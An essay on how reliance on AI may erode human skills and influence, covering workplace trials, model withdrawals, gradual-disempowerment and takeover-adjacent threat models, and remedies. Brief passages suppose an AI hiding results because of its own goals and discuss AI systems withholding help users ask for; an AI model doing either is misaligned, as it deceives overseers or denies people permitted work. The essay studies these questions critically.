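Officials mostly use AI to draft and summarise documents. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A closer evaluation of the Department for Business and Trade's own trial, published in 2025, found that staff summarised documents faster and better with Copilot, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

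The British government has also built Consult, an AI that sorts the public's replies to policy proposals. In 2025 it analysed about 2,000 replies on the regulation of cosmetic procedures in Scotland and found nearly the same themes as officials did. This saves a lot of tedious reading, but the reading is also how a new official finds out what beauticians and their customers worry about, and she probably learns less from a list of themes.

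None of these evaluations tested whether officials became better or worse at doing the work themselves, and three months would have been too short to find out. A department could test this cheaply by having some officials analyse a set of replies by hand each year and comparing their work with that of officials who had used the AI throughout.

There is better evidence that institutions don't always check what AI writes. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later explained that an intern and a law clerk had used AI for the drafts, and the rulings had gone out before the usual review. Both courts had a review procedure and people able to carry it out, but didn't follow it. Employees of the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines are safe enough to sell, told CNN that an AI introduced there in June 2025 had invented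 studies. They caught the fake studies because they knew the subject or looked them up.

An Australian government department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report, published in July 2025, cited research that doesn't exist and misquoted a court judgment on Robodebt. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors. Deloitte acknowledged that it had used AI and refunded part of the fee. The department said the recommendations still stood, which may be true, but it had accepted the report without noticing that some of the sources were invented.

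### Signing what nobody can judge

Policy advice is a particular worry because officials can approve an analysis without being able to judge it. Suppose an official has to advise a minister on cutting a tax, and an AI gives her a sensible-looking forecast, three options and a draft letter. She doesn't know which assumption the forecast depends on, and she can't tell whether the AI has left out a better option. She is free to reject its advice, but she has no grounds for doing so. She and the minister both sign, so the file records a decision by two responsible people, though they no longer have real control over it. Some writers on AI risk fear that a whole society could lose control in the same way, which they call gradual disempowerment.

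In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) similarly argue that requiring a human to approve each step in the use of an AI-enabled weapon doesn't ensure control, because that person may not understand the system or have time to step in. They think well-trained judgment and intuition can make up for much of this. That may work for today's officers and officials, but their successors may get too little practice to develop such judgment.

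Ministers have always signed things they couldn't check. No AI was involved when Australia's Cabinet approved the Robodebt scheme without knowing that it relied on income averaging. Governments usually cope because somebody else can check. Finance ministries challenge other departments' figures, and auditors and opposition politicians look for mistakes because it is their job or it helps them. A minister doesn't need to be an expert as long as she can consult one who has no reason to agree with the advice. This protection would weaken if the department, the finance ministry and the auditors all consulted the same AI, since they would probably miss the same errors.

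AI could also make weak institutions stronger. A small town council may have no economist and only a part-time lawyer, so it has little expertise to lose. A good AI could help it question a developer's traffic forecast for the first time. Some evidence for this comes from medicine. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to primary care clinics in Nairobi, where an AI warned some clinicians of possible mistakes. Clinicians who had the AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than those who didn't. Over time they also triggered fewer of its serious warnings, which suggests they were learning from it.

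An AI might have helped with Robodebt, but only if the government had wanted better advice. If ministers had been able to use one to search the departments' files, it could have shown them the lawyers' warning, and it would have had no career reason to withhold it. But the minister responsible had already signed a document in February 2015 noting that the law would need to change.

The council would be borrowing its new expertise. If the supplier withdrew the AI, the council would be back where it started. The danger comes if national government notices how well the council copes, closes an office that does work such as approving the safety of tall buildings, and leaves that work to the council, which couldn't do it without the AI.

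## Whether the loss would matter, and when it would be a catastrophe

A town council that relies on an AI for expertise is in trouble if it loses the AI, but it is hard to say what the town is missing if the AI stays available. In 1900, millions of people could harness a horse and drive it through a crowded street. Hardly anyone can now, and few think governments should have preserved the skill in case cars stopped working. If AI is better than doctors at diagnosis and stays available, people may miss doctors' diagnostic skill just as little.

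This objection gets stronger when we consider the time and harm involved in keeping a skill. A doctor spends about ten years learning to diagnose. If she practises by making real decisions that an AI would make better, some of her patients get worse care. Anyone who wants to preserve her skill has to explain what benefit justifies this. Depending on others is also normal. Most people in cities couldn't grow their own food and would go hungry within weeks if farming and deliveries stopped. They accept that risk because avoiding it would mean spending their lives farming.

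There are four main replies. The AI may fail, or someone may withdraw it. It may make mistakes that only an expert would notice. Somebody still has to decide what the AI is for. And people may value understanding things and governing themselves even if an AI would get better results.

### When the AI goes away

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it had no choice but to switch both models off for everyone, and did so that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that such controls can also apply to models built into their internal tools and automated agents.

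The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Customers began regaining access to the models the next day, 19 days after losing it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

Both models were working when a government decided they were a security risk, and no improvement in their accuracy would have prevented that decision. Better models may even be more likely to be subject to such orders, because governments worry most about the most powerful ones.

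Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among technology and cybersecurity companies. But the suspension was a weak test of dependence. Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and the order didn't cover its competitors, so few customers had to go back to working by hand. We also can't judge from their complaints how well they worked while it lasted.

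Economists have studied an earlier ban more closely. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked it there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 people, Italian programmers' output fell by roughly half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians looked for ways around the block. In a later analysis, of more than 36,000 people, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

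The two analyses don't agree very well, and ChatGPT had been out for only four months, so hardly anyone could have lost a skill by relying on it. The same comparison would be much more informative now, with programmers who have used AI for years. The Finnish accounting firm is better evidence of what happens after long reliance. Two years after it withdrew its software, its accountants were still relearning the work.

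The June withdrawal also suggests that a hospital could keep a spare AI instead of spare doctors, as a cheaper precaution. Suppose a hospital loses its AI for a month in one year in 20. If it also pays for a second AI that fails just as often, for unrelated reasons, it will lose both in the same year only once in 400 years, and even then usually in different months. A second subscription would probably cost far less than a staff of diagnosticians who can work unaided.

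One AI can back up another only if the two would fail for unrelated reasons. They may run on the same chips or in the same data centres, and a future government order could cover every model above some level of capability. Human skill is therefore most valuable as a reserve against a long failure that affects all suppliers at once. No such failure has happened yet, so it is hard to say how much that protection is worth.

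### Mistakes that only an expert would notice

The history of scurvy shows how relying on something nobody understands can go wrong. In 1795 the Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice to its sailors, and the disease almost disappeared from its ships. Nobody knew why the juice worked. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, whose juice contains much less vitamin C. Hardly anyone noticed that the new juice was less effective, because steamships had made voyages so short that sailors seldom went without fresh food for long.

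When polar explorers later got scurvy, many doctors decided that citrus had never been the cure and blamed tainted meat. In 1918, Harriette Chick and her colleagues finally showed that lime juice was far weaker against the disease than lemon juice.

An AI could fail in much the same way. Its supplier might replace it with a version that is cheaper to run. If the cases that followed were easy, the difference might not show until after the people who could have spotted it had retired.

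But the scurvy case only partly supports keeping experts. The navy's doctors had never had the relevant understanding, so they couldn't have lost it, and a good AI would probably have found the difference between the two juices much sooner. The argument for experts also gets weaker as AI improves and leaves them fewer mistakes to correct. Experts matter most where results take years to appear, or where someone has a reason to hide them, as an AI with goals of its own would.

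### If the AI were perfectly reliable

If the AI never failed or made a mistake, and nobody ever took it away, the arguments about withdrawal and hidden errors would no longer apply, but those about purpose and self-government still would.

An AI can correctly predict what will happen without settling what to do. Suppose a singer with throat cancer can have an operation that will give her ten more years but take away her voice, or a treatment that will give her six years and let her keep singing. Even if the AI predicts both outcomes perfectly, she still has to choose between them.

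A good enough AI might also know what the singer would choose. When a patient is unconscious, doctors already rely on relatives to guess what the patient would have wanted. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives guessed correctly 68 percent of the time, and an AI could well do better. But most patients who are awake want their doctors to ask them, even if the doctors could predict the answer. The singer may also have no settled preference for the AI to predict until she has thought about the choice.

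Still, deciding what an AI is for takes much less expertise than doing its work. Someone who takes a taxi needs to know where she could go and roughly what it would cost, but not how to drive. The need to make such decisions is therefore a good reason to want patients, voters and ministers who understand their options, but not a reason to keep thousands of people who can read a scan unaided.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a despot very like a perfectly reliable AI, one who was wise, well informed and entirely good. He thought the despot's subjects would become passive, because few people think hard about public questions when their thinking can't change anything. His objection holds even if the despot never makes a mistake.

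The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because she lives well only as long as he chooses to be kind. Others would reply that a power nobody ever misuses does no harm. Pettit's point is harder to dismiss if a company or a government owns the AI, because we can't infer the owner's reliability from the AI's.

Even if understanding is valuable for its own sake, we still have to decide how much to give up for it. Few people would accept more missed breast cancers so that radiologists could understand mammograms more deeply. The argument for preserving human understanding is more convincing in mathematics, where working without AI seldom leads to deaths. But anyone who wants to understand mathematics can study it as a hobby, much as people still play chess. Self-government is harder to preserve this way, because one well-informed citizen can't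 do it alone.

### How dependence could become a catastrophe

A loss can matter without being a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. It reserves "existential" for risks from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

People can rebuild hospitals and power stations after a war or a pandemic because enough of them know how. If only machines could do this work, and the disaster destroyed the machines too, people might never recover. E. M. Forster imagined something like this in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. People live underground and depend on a machine that nobody understands as a whole, and they die when it breaks down. A few others, who have learned to live on the surface without it, survive.

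For this to happen in reality, a disaster would have to destroy nearly every useful machine and book while leaving people alive. Some AI models already run on a laptop, so a complete loss seems unlikely. A partial loss could still make recovery much slower.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell describes a slower route to catastrophe, in which nothing breaks down. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on learning and teaching, which was necessary because a civilisation could survive only if each generation passed it on to the next. If machines can both store our knowledge and apply it, years of study may seem pointless to each person, but if everybody stops studying, humanity loses its autonomy. Russell thinks well-designed machines might recognise this and refuse to do everything for us, but that short-sighted people might overrule them. He expects the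 process to be very hard to reverse once the practical reason to learn has gone.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues add competition to this account. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika describe organisations that hand control to AI to keep up with their rivals. Displaced workers find it hard to return, and people have little reason to gain skills. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that AI could make the world so fast and complicated that only more AI could manage it. If a country then wanted to go back to human decisions, people might be unable to keep up. Hendrycks and his colleagues think many people would consider this a permanent catastrophe, even if everyone were well fed.

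An AI that knows how to run a civilisation could also teach people how to run it, which is a weakness in both accounts. Russell and Hendrycks both compare the outcome to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines do everything for people living on a spaceship. At the end, though, the passengers return to Earth and start farming. The loss would be permanent only if people never wanted their abilities back, or if whoever controlled the machines wouldn't let them relearn.

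Competitive pressure also varies. A trading firm that insists on human decisions may go bankrupt, but courts don't compete for customers, and the law can require a doctor to sign a report. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a plausible scenario, but we have no data on how far competition would override such rules.

Lost ability could also make some other disaster more likely. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, first lists ways in which someone could release an AI that humanity can neither stop nor survive. It then lists four conditions in society that could lead to such a release: unsafe races between developers, economic displacement, human enfeeblement ("Type 2c"), and poor discussion of AI's existential risks. If people get worse at reasoning, they may also get worse at deciding which AIs are safe to release.

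This version needs fewer assumptions than Russell's, because the loss doesn't have to be complete or permanent. But it depends heavily on which abilities people lose. Someone who can't do long division can still ask whether a company has tested its AI properly, but a regulator who has forgotten how such tests work is much less likely to notice if the company hasn't done them properly.

### Gradual disempowerment

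*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could also lose influence without losing any skills. It notes that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Workers could strike, and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can replace them all, a government that ignores its citizens has much less to fear.

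Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. People who earn less have less influence over politics, and a government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has more reason to listen to those companies than to voters. Public opinion might not correct this, because by then AI would be producing much of what voters read and watch. People could become unable to change course even though no AI had seized power. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe because humanity would have permanently lost its influence over its own future.

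A country in this position might still have 10,000 excellent radiologists, but they would have no bargaining power if nobody needed them. Regular practice without AI could protect people from enfeeblement, but not from losing their bargaining power.

We already have some evidence about governments that don't need much from their citizens. Political scientists have long argued that states that live off oil can ignore their people because they don't depend on their citizens' taxes. But Norway has a lot of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Pensioners are another counterexample, since most of them don't work but politicians in democracies are still careful not to upset them.

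However, Norway and its pensioners both depend on institutions run by people whose work is still needed. We can't tell whether those institutions would last in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed.

Another objection is that people whose AIs really served them could ask those AIs to warn them and help them organise against the trend. For that to work, people would have to act before they lost their influence. They would also have to agree on what to do while rival companies and countries still had good reasons to carry on.

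### Losing the capacity to care

Rousse argues that the main risk is that people will stop being involved in the world and with each other, not the loss of knowledge and autonomy that worries Russell.

Rousse thinks people form values by caring about things and finding words for them, whereas researchers who try to align AI with human values often treat those values as something that already exists and that an AI could learn. If Rousse is right, an AI that is very good at giving people what they already want could keep them from discovering what else they might come to want.

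The phrase "sexual harassment" is one of Rousse's examples. Once women had a name for something many of them had experienced separately, they could see it more clearly and organise against it. If an AI had drafted each woman's complaint, the letters might have been better, but the women might never have worked out what their complaints had in common.

This also answers the suggestion that a perfect AI could choose for the singer with throat cancer. The AI might correctly predict what she would choose given her current values, but making the decision herself might have changed those values.

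Mill made a similar argument about rule by a good despot. He wrote that "the food of feeling is action" and thought that people with nothing to do for their country would stop caring about it.

People may find other things to care about, though. Many people who retire comfortably spend more time on their gardens or their grandchildren, and people who no longer had to work because of AI might do the same. Rousse's worry applies mainly to an AI that also arranges their friendships and writes their letters to their grandchildren. Caring is also not always good, as Rousse accepts, since members of a drug cartel care about their business.

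It is debatable whether losing this capacity would be a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for life's purpose, in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of meaning. Someone who thinks a good life is a pleasant one would see little wrong with that, while someone who agrees with Rousse might think it almost as bad as extinction.

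### How experts rank the risk

The second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts published in February 2026 with Yoshua Bengio as chair, lists "risks to human autonomy" among AI's effects on society. It describes early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, and it cites the drop in detection found in the Polish colonoscopy study. It doesn't rank this risk against others or estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

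*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) does rank AI risks. In a Delphi study in late 2025, 272 AI experts estimated how severe each of 24 risks would be over the next five years. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy around the world.

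The 24 risks are the categories in the AI Risk Repository, which splits the reliance problem between overreliance and loss of human agency. Experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 111 reported expertise in overreliance and 127 in loss of agency.

Overreliance ranked 20th out of 24 risks for severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first in that vote, with 26.8 percent of experts choosing them. Loss of agency was not in the top five on either list.

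The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. On average, they gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance and only five risks more than 10 percent. Overreliance and loss of agency were not among those five, so their averages were roughly 5 to 10 percent.

That is surprisingly high for a process that might take decades. One reason may be that $100 billion is only about a tenth of one percent of what the world produces in a year. A few expensive AI failures could cause that much damage without anyone having lost a skill. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues note that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

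The study may also understate the long-term problem. The experts rated harm in ten areas, such as deaths, money, privacy and democracy, but not the loss of human ability itself. If every doctor forgot how to diagnose and the AI kept working, the harm would hardly register on this scale. Five years is too short for a generation of experts to retire. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a severe attack than a gradual change in society. So the low rank for severity is weak evidence that overreliance would do little harm over several decades.

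Some of the experts' comments describe this longer process. One wrote that overreliance "evolves silently" and is very hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it. Another picked loss of agency as a top concern because they expected people to neglect it over the next five years, which might be the only time to prevent the worst outcomes. A third gave loss of agency a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, or 5 percent with precautions, and mentioned gradual disempowerment as one reason.

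Experts also disagreed about who should deal with the problem. The one who gave the 10 percent estimate held users mainly responsible, because they decide what to delegate. Another blamed the developers of general-purpose AI, whose designs determine how much people decide for themselves. A third pointed out that even if developers find ways to reduce overreliance, the companies that buy their AI may have good reasons not to use those methods. For most of the 24 risks, the panel gave developers and governments the main responsibility and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, calls this a "responsibility gap". Similarly, the hospital managers who saved money on training didn't bear most of the harm.

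## Ways to keep human ability while using AI

In the opening example, the head of the hospital department stopped making doctors write down their own diagnosis first, to save ten minutes per patient. This gave up a good way to protect their skills. She could have kept much of the benefit in far less time by requiring it for a random one in 20 patients. Suppose the department has 40 doctors and sees 40,000 patients a year. Ten minutes for every patient adds up to about 6,700 hours, roughly the working time of four doctors. Doing it for one in 20 would take about 330 hours, and each doctor would still diagnose about one patient a week alone.

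Nobody knows whether one patient a week is enough to maintain a diagnostician's skills. But the example suggests that practice can take little time if somebody is willing to organise it.

### Practice in the professions

Writing down their own answer before seeing the AI's makes people think before it can sway them. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that prompt this kind of thinking, including one that asked for people's own decision first. With these designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when the AI only explained its advice. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so managers who adopt them should expect complaints.

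Making a judgment before seeing the AI's can reduce accuracy if the AI is more accurate than the person. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. A hospital can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by using the AI's diagnosis as the final one.

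Aviation has gone further than medicine in making experts practise without automation. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days to carry passengers, though those made in a simulator can count. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable, the problem the crew of Air France flight 447 faced. On ordinary flights, regulators only encourage pilots to fly by hand. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the Federal Aviation Administration couldn't tell how often airline pilots did so.

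Recent practice seems to matter. In another 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total experience did. This doesn't prove that the rules prevent accidents, which are too rare for a good test. The study also covered only aircraft handling, while the pilots in Casner's earlier experiment had more trouble with mental tasks. The equivalent for a doctor would be to practise working out whole cases, because that is the part an AI takes over.

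Radiologists can't practise as pilots do, by switching the machine off during ordinary work, because the Swedish trial suggests they would miss more cancers. Practising on old scans avoids this problem, because the patients have already been diagnosed, and it lets the radiologist check her answer immediately. Radiologists in Britain's breast screening programme already read sets of difficult test cases twice a year, under a scheme called PERFORMS. Such tests can reveal lost skill but probably not complacency, since people pay attention when they know they are being tested.

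Medical boards could add a test taken without AI to recertification, which many American doctors go through periodically to renew their specialist credentials. The evidence that recertification improves care is weak. In 2014, John Hayes and colleagues compared doctors at four veterans' hospitals who had to renew their certification with doctors who didn't, and found no significant difference on ten measures of primary care. The exempt doctors had qualified earlier, so experience may have made up for not taking the exams. Doctors already resent these exams, and would resent one even more if it tested a skill they no longer used at work.

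Recent medical guidance mostly concerns using AI safely. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance under seven headings, which cover governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety problems, bias, and staff training. None is about maintaining the skills to work without AI.

Medical schools have done somewhat more. The Association of American Medical Colleges published seven principles for using AI in 2025, and Dartmouth's medical school has announced AI teaching across all four years. Tsim and colleagues think such policies miss the most important decision, which a trainee makes each time she opens a chatbot. They cite a survey in which 85.5 percent of medical trainees already used AI tools, but 97.1 percent had no formal training in them.

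Their alternative is to decide task by task how a trainee should use AI. She can leave some tasks entirely to the AI. For others, she should do the reasoning herself and use the AI for support. She should do a third group only with a human teacher, because they need ethical or physical judgment or because she would learn too little if she used an AI. As she gains experience, she takes on more herself, and eventually she and the AI can do work that neither could do alone.

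This scheme is sensible, but it requires beginners to judge their own ability, which they do badly. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students who examined simulated patients. Depending on the task, 95 to 98 percent overestimated how well they had done. A supervisor would therefore have to sort the tasks at first, and supervisors' time is already scarce. Nobody has tested whether trainees who follow the scheme become better doctors.

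### Teaching with AI

Schools can withhold answers more easily than hospitals can, because no one depends on the answer to a maths exercise. The main difficulty is getting students to do the work. In the high-school trial with a GPT-4 maths tutor, only the version that gave solutions did detectable harm.

A Stanford review from November 2026 also found that students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them. But neither kind of use helped consistently, so choosing an AI that explains isn't enough. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers the review considered could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026).

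Three randomised trials published in 2026 also had very different results:

| Trial | How students used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of lessons led by a teacher | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Optional help within Khan Academy, an online learning site | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
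| One US university, 30 instructors | Access as part of a course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student up to about the 60th percentile of the class. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) describes it as more than a year of typical progress, though stronger students gained most. Google makes the tutor, so an independent trial would be useful. The loss at the American university, which Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

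*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor, which explains the result there. Students may well prefer a chatbot that gives them the answer to a tutor that asks questions. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students with questions, but students could turn it off at any time. In Sierra Leone a teacher led the sessions, which may be why students there used the AI to learn. This is only a reasonable guess, based on three trials in very different places.

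In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The case for a ban is strongest for young children, because they are still learning to read, write and calculate.

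But a ban deprives students of any benefit from a good AI tutor, and it can't stop them from using AI at home. New York blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023 and lifted the block four months later. Schools may do better to hold exams without AI, which give students a reason to learn no matter how they do their homework. Contests that forbid AI may have given some programmers on Codeforces the same reason.

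### What AI developers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a description of how they want their models to behave, and both now address reliance. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, tells Claude not to encourage people to rely on it more than is good for them. Its test is whether people "would endorse on reflection" the way they rely on Claude. A user who needs a working script may have no interest in learning to program, so Claude can just supply it. The situation is different if the person has mentioned wanting to become a better programmer.

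OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026, making human agency one of five core values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

Neither company claims that its models always behave this way. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic likewise warns in its introduction to *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may depart from the document. It promises to be open about this, for example in its published model reports.

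Outsiders could easily test part of this by sending a model the same medical question from two invented users, one revising for an exam and one with a patient waiting. A model that follows these documents should help the first user reason through the question and give the second an answer. Harder cases would be more informative, such as a junior doctor on a quiet night shift who hasn't said whether she wants to learn. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are too obvious to give much guidance on difficult cases.

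Companies can also study real conversations. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations to find out how often Claude undermined people's own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions, and concluded that the potential for this appears to be increasing. Such a study can catch an AI that pushes people towards a decision, but it can't detect a doctor who gets excellent answers every day and slowly forgets how to work them out, because nothing in her conversations would look wrong.

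To find that out, a company would have to test people without the AI. It could randomly give some users the normal model and others a version designed to help them learn, then test both groups unaided six months later. It could also ask whether they were happy with how much they had relied on the AI, which is close to what Anthropic means by endorsing that reliance on reflection. With about 700 people in each group, the company would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations in test scores. Volunteers should be easy to find, since ChatGPT alone had around 700 million users by mid-2025. Anthropic's trial with 52 engineers was a useful start, but it compared having an AI with having none, and couldn't show which way of helping is best over several months.

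AI safety researchers have rarely studied the problem. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only ten were about threats to people's thinking or mental health, and none were about deskilling.

A keyword search misses papers that describe the problem in other words, and most research on deskilling appears in medical and education journals that Chalkidis and Søgaard didn't search. So their count shows neglect among people who build and study AI models, not among researchers generally. They suggest that companies concentrate on harms the law already covers or that a tester can spot in a single reply. Loss of skill develops over many conversations, and preventing it may reduce how much people use the product.

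Chalkidis and Søgaard propose training AI models to ask users more questions. As a demonstration, they told the AI model DeepSeek V3.2 to balance users' requests against protecting their cognitive abilities. When someone then asked for a recipe, the model asked about their preferences instead of immediately producing a long answer. This was one of three toy examples, and they didn't test whether anyone learned more.

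Developers could also make an AI's answers easier to question. Gutoreva and colleagues want AI to give reasons, indicate its uncertainty and draw on varied sources. But this only helps if people care enough to look at that information. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical prediction system that shows doctors the past patients most similar to the current one. The people who helped build the system loved this feature, but other users ignored it. Marai's group also saw clinicians trust the system unconditionally, even when the group knew the predictions were wrong.

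### Should an AI ever withhold help?

An AI that protects people's skills will sometimes have to give them less help than they ask for. This could be criticized as paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. For example, someone who asks for a recipe may be tired and hungry, and have no interest in becoming a better cook.

Anthropic and OpenAI both take the charge seriously. Anthropic tells Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and warns that "failing to be helpful is costly" in most cases. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her regret as her decision.

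People often can't tell what they are losing when AI helps them. The high-school students who did worse after using the GPT-4 tutor didn't think they had learned less, and many might have chosen hints over answers if they had known. This is the best argument for withholding help, but it mainly supports telling people about the risk. An adult who knows the risk and still wants the answer has made a choice about her own life, and an AI company has little standing to overrule her.

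Withholding help is easier to justify when the user has asked the AI in advance to hold back. A student might tell an AI on Sunday to give her only hints until her exam on Friday. On Wednesday night she is tired and asks for the full solution. If the AI refuses, it overrides what she wants now, but if it complies at once, her earlier request had no effect. It could remind her of that request and ask her to try one more step, then give her the solution if she still wants it. Schools can reasonably set stricter rules for children, as they already do with calculators in exams.

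Chalkidis and Søgaard would go further for people who use AI compulsively. They favour time limits that shut the system down, because someone with an addiction will probably ignore a suggestion to take a break. Such limits could make sense for addiction, but they would be a poor way to preserve professional skill. A doctor might reach her limit while treating a patient who never agreed to worse care for the sake of the doctor's training.

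Anthropic's test also leaves out people who aren't part of the conversation. Every programmer might sensibly decide, on reflection, that they don't need to understand the code their AI writes. All of this reliance would pass the test, but the profession would lose the skill. To prevent that, an AI would have to withhold help from one person for the benefit of strangers, which is much harder to defend than withholding it for that person's own good. A licensing body or a government is better placed to act, because it can openly require all programmers to keep the skill and pay them for the extra work.

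### Oversight law, reserves and measurement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding who gets welfare benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

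These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force in July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much when the duties do apply, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent it. The requirement for competence is more promising, if regulators interpret it as requiring doctors to be able to judge a case without the AI. If they accept a short course on using the software, a hospital could comply with the Act while its doctors' diagnostic skills declined. Strict tests of competence could also keep small hospitals from using an AI that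 would help their patients, and the EU would have to take that into account.

Governments could also pay for a reserve of experts who keep working without AI. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, which it had dropped years earlier, because the navy was worried about attacks on satellite navigation. Merchant navy officers had still needed the skill for their licences, so there were people left to teach it. If every hospital had given up diagnosing patients without AI, nobody would be left to teach doctors how to do it.

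A small reserve of people who practice working without AI would be fairly cheap. If a government paid 500 diagnosticians, who cost $400,000 a year each, to work without AI one day a week, it would spend $40 million a year. They could re-diagnose patients whom an AI had diagnosed, so no patient would get worse care, and their disagreements with the AI would help hospitals notice if a new version was worse. They could also train others in an emergency, although 500 people couldn't quickly replace an AI that served a whole country.

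The main danger is that a government would stop paying for the reserve, because it looks like a waste of money in every year when nothing goes wrong. The United States used up much of its emergency stock of protective masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't properly replaced them when Covid-19 arrived. Skills are harder to count than masks, so the reserve could deteriorate unnoticed unless somebody tested its members.

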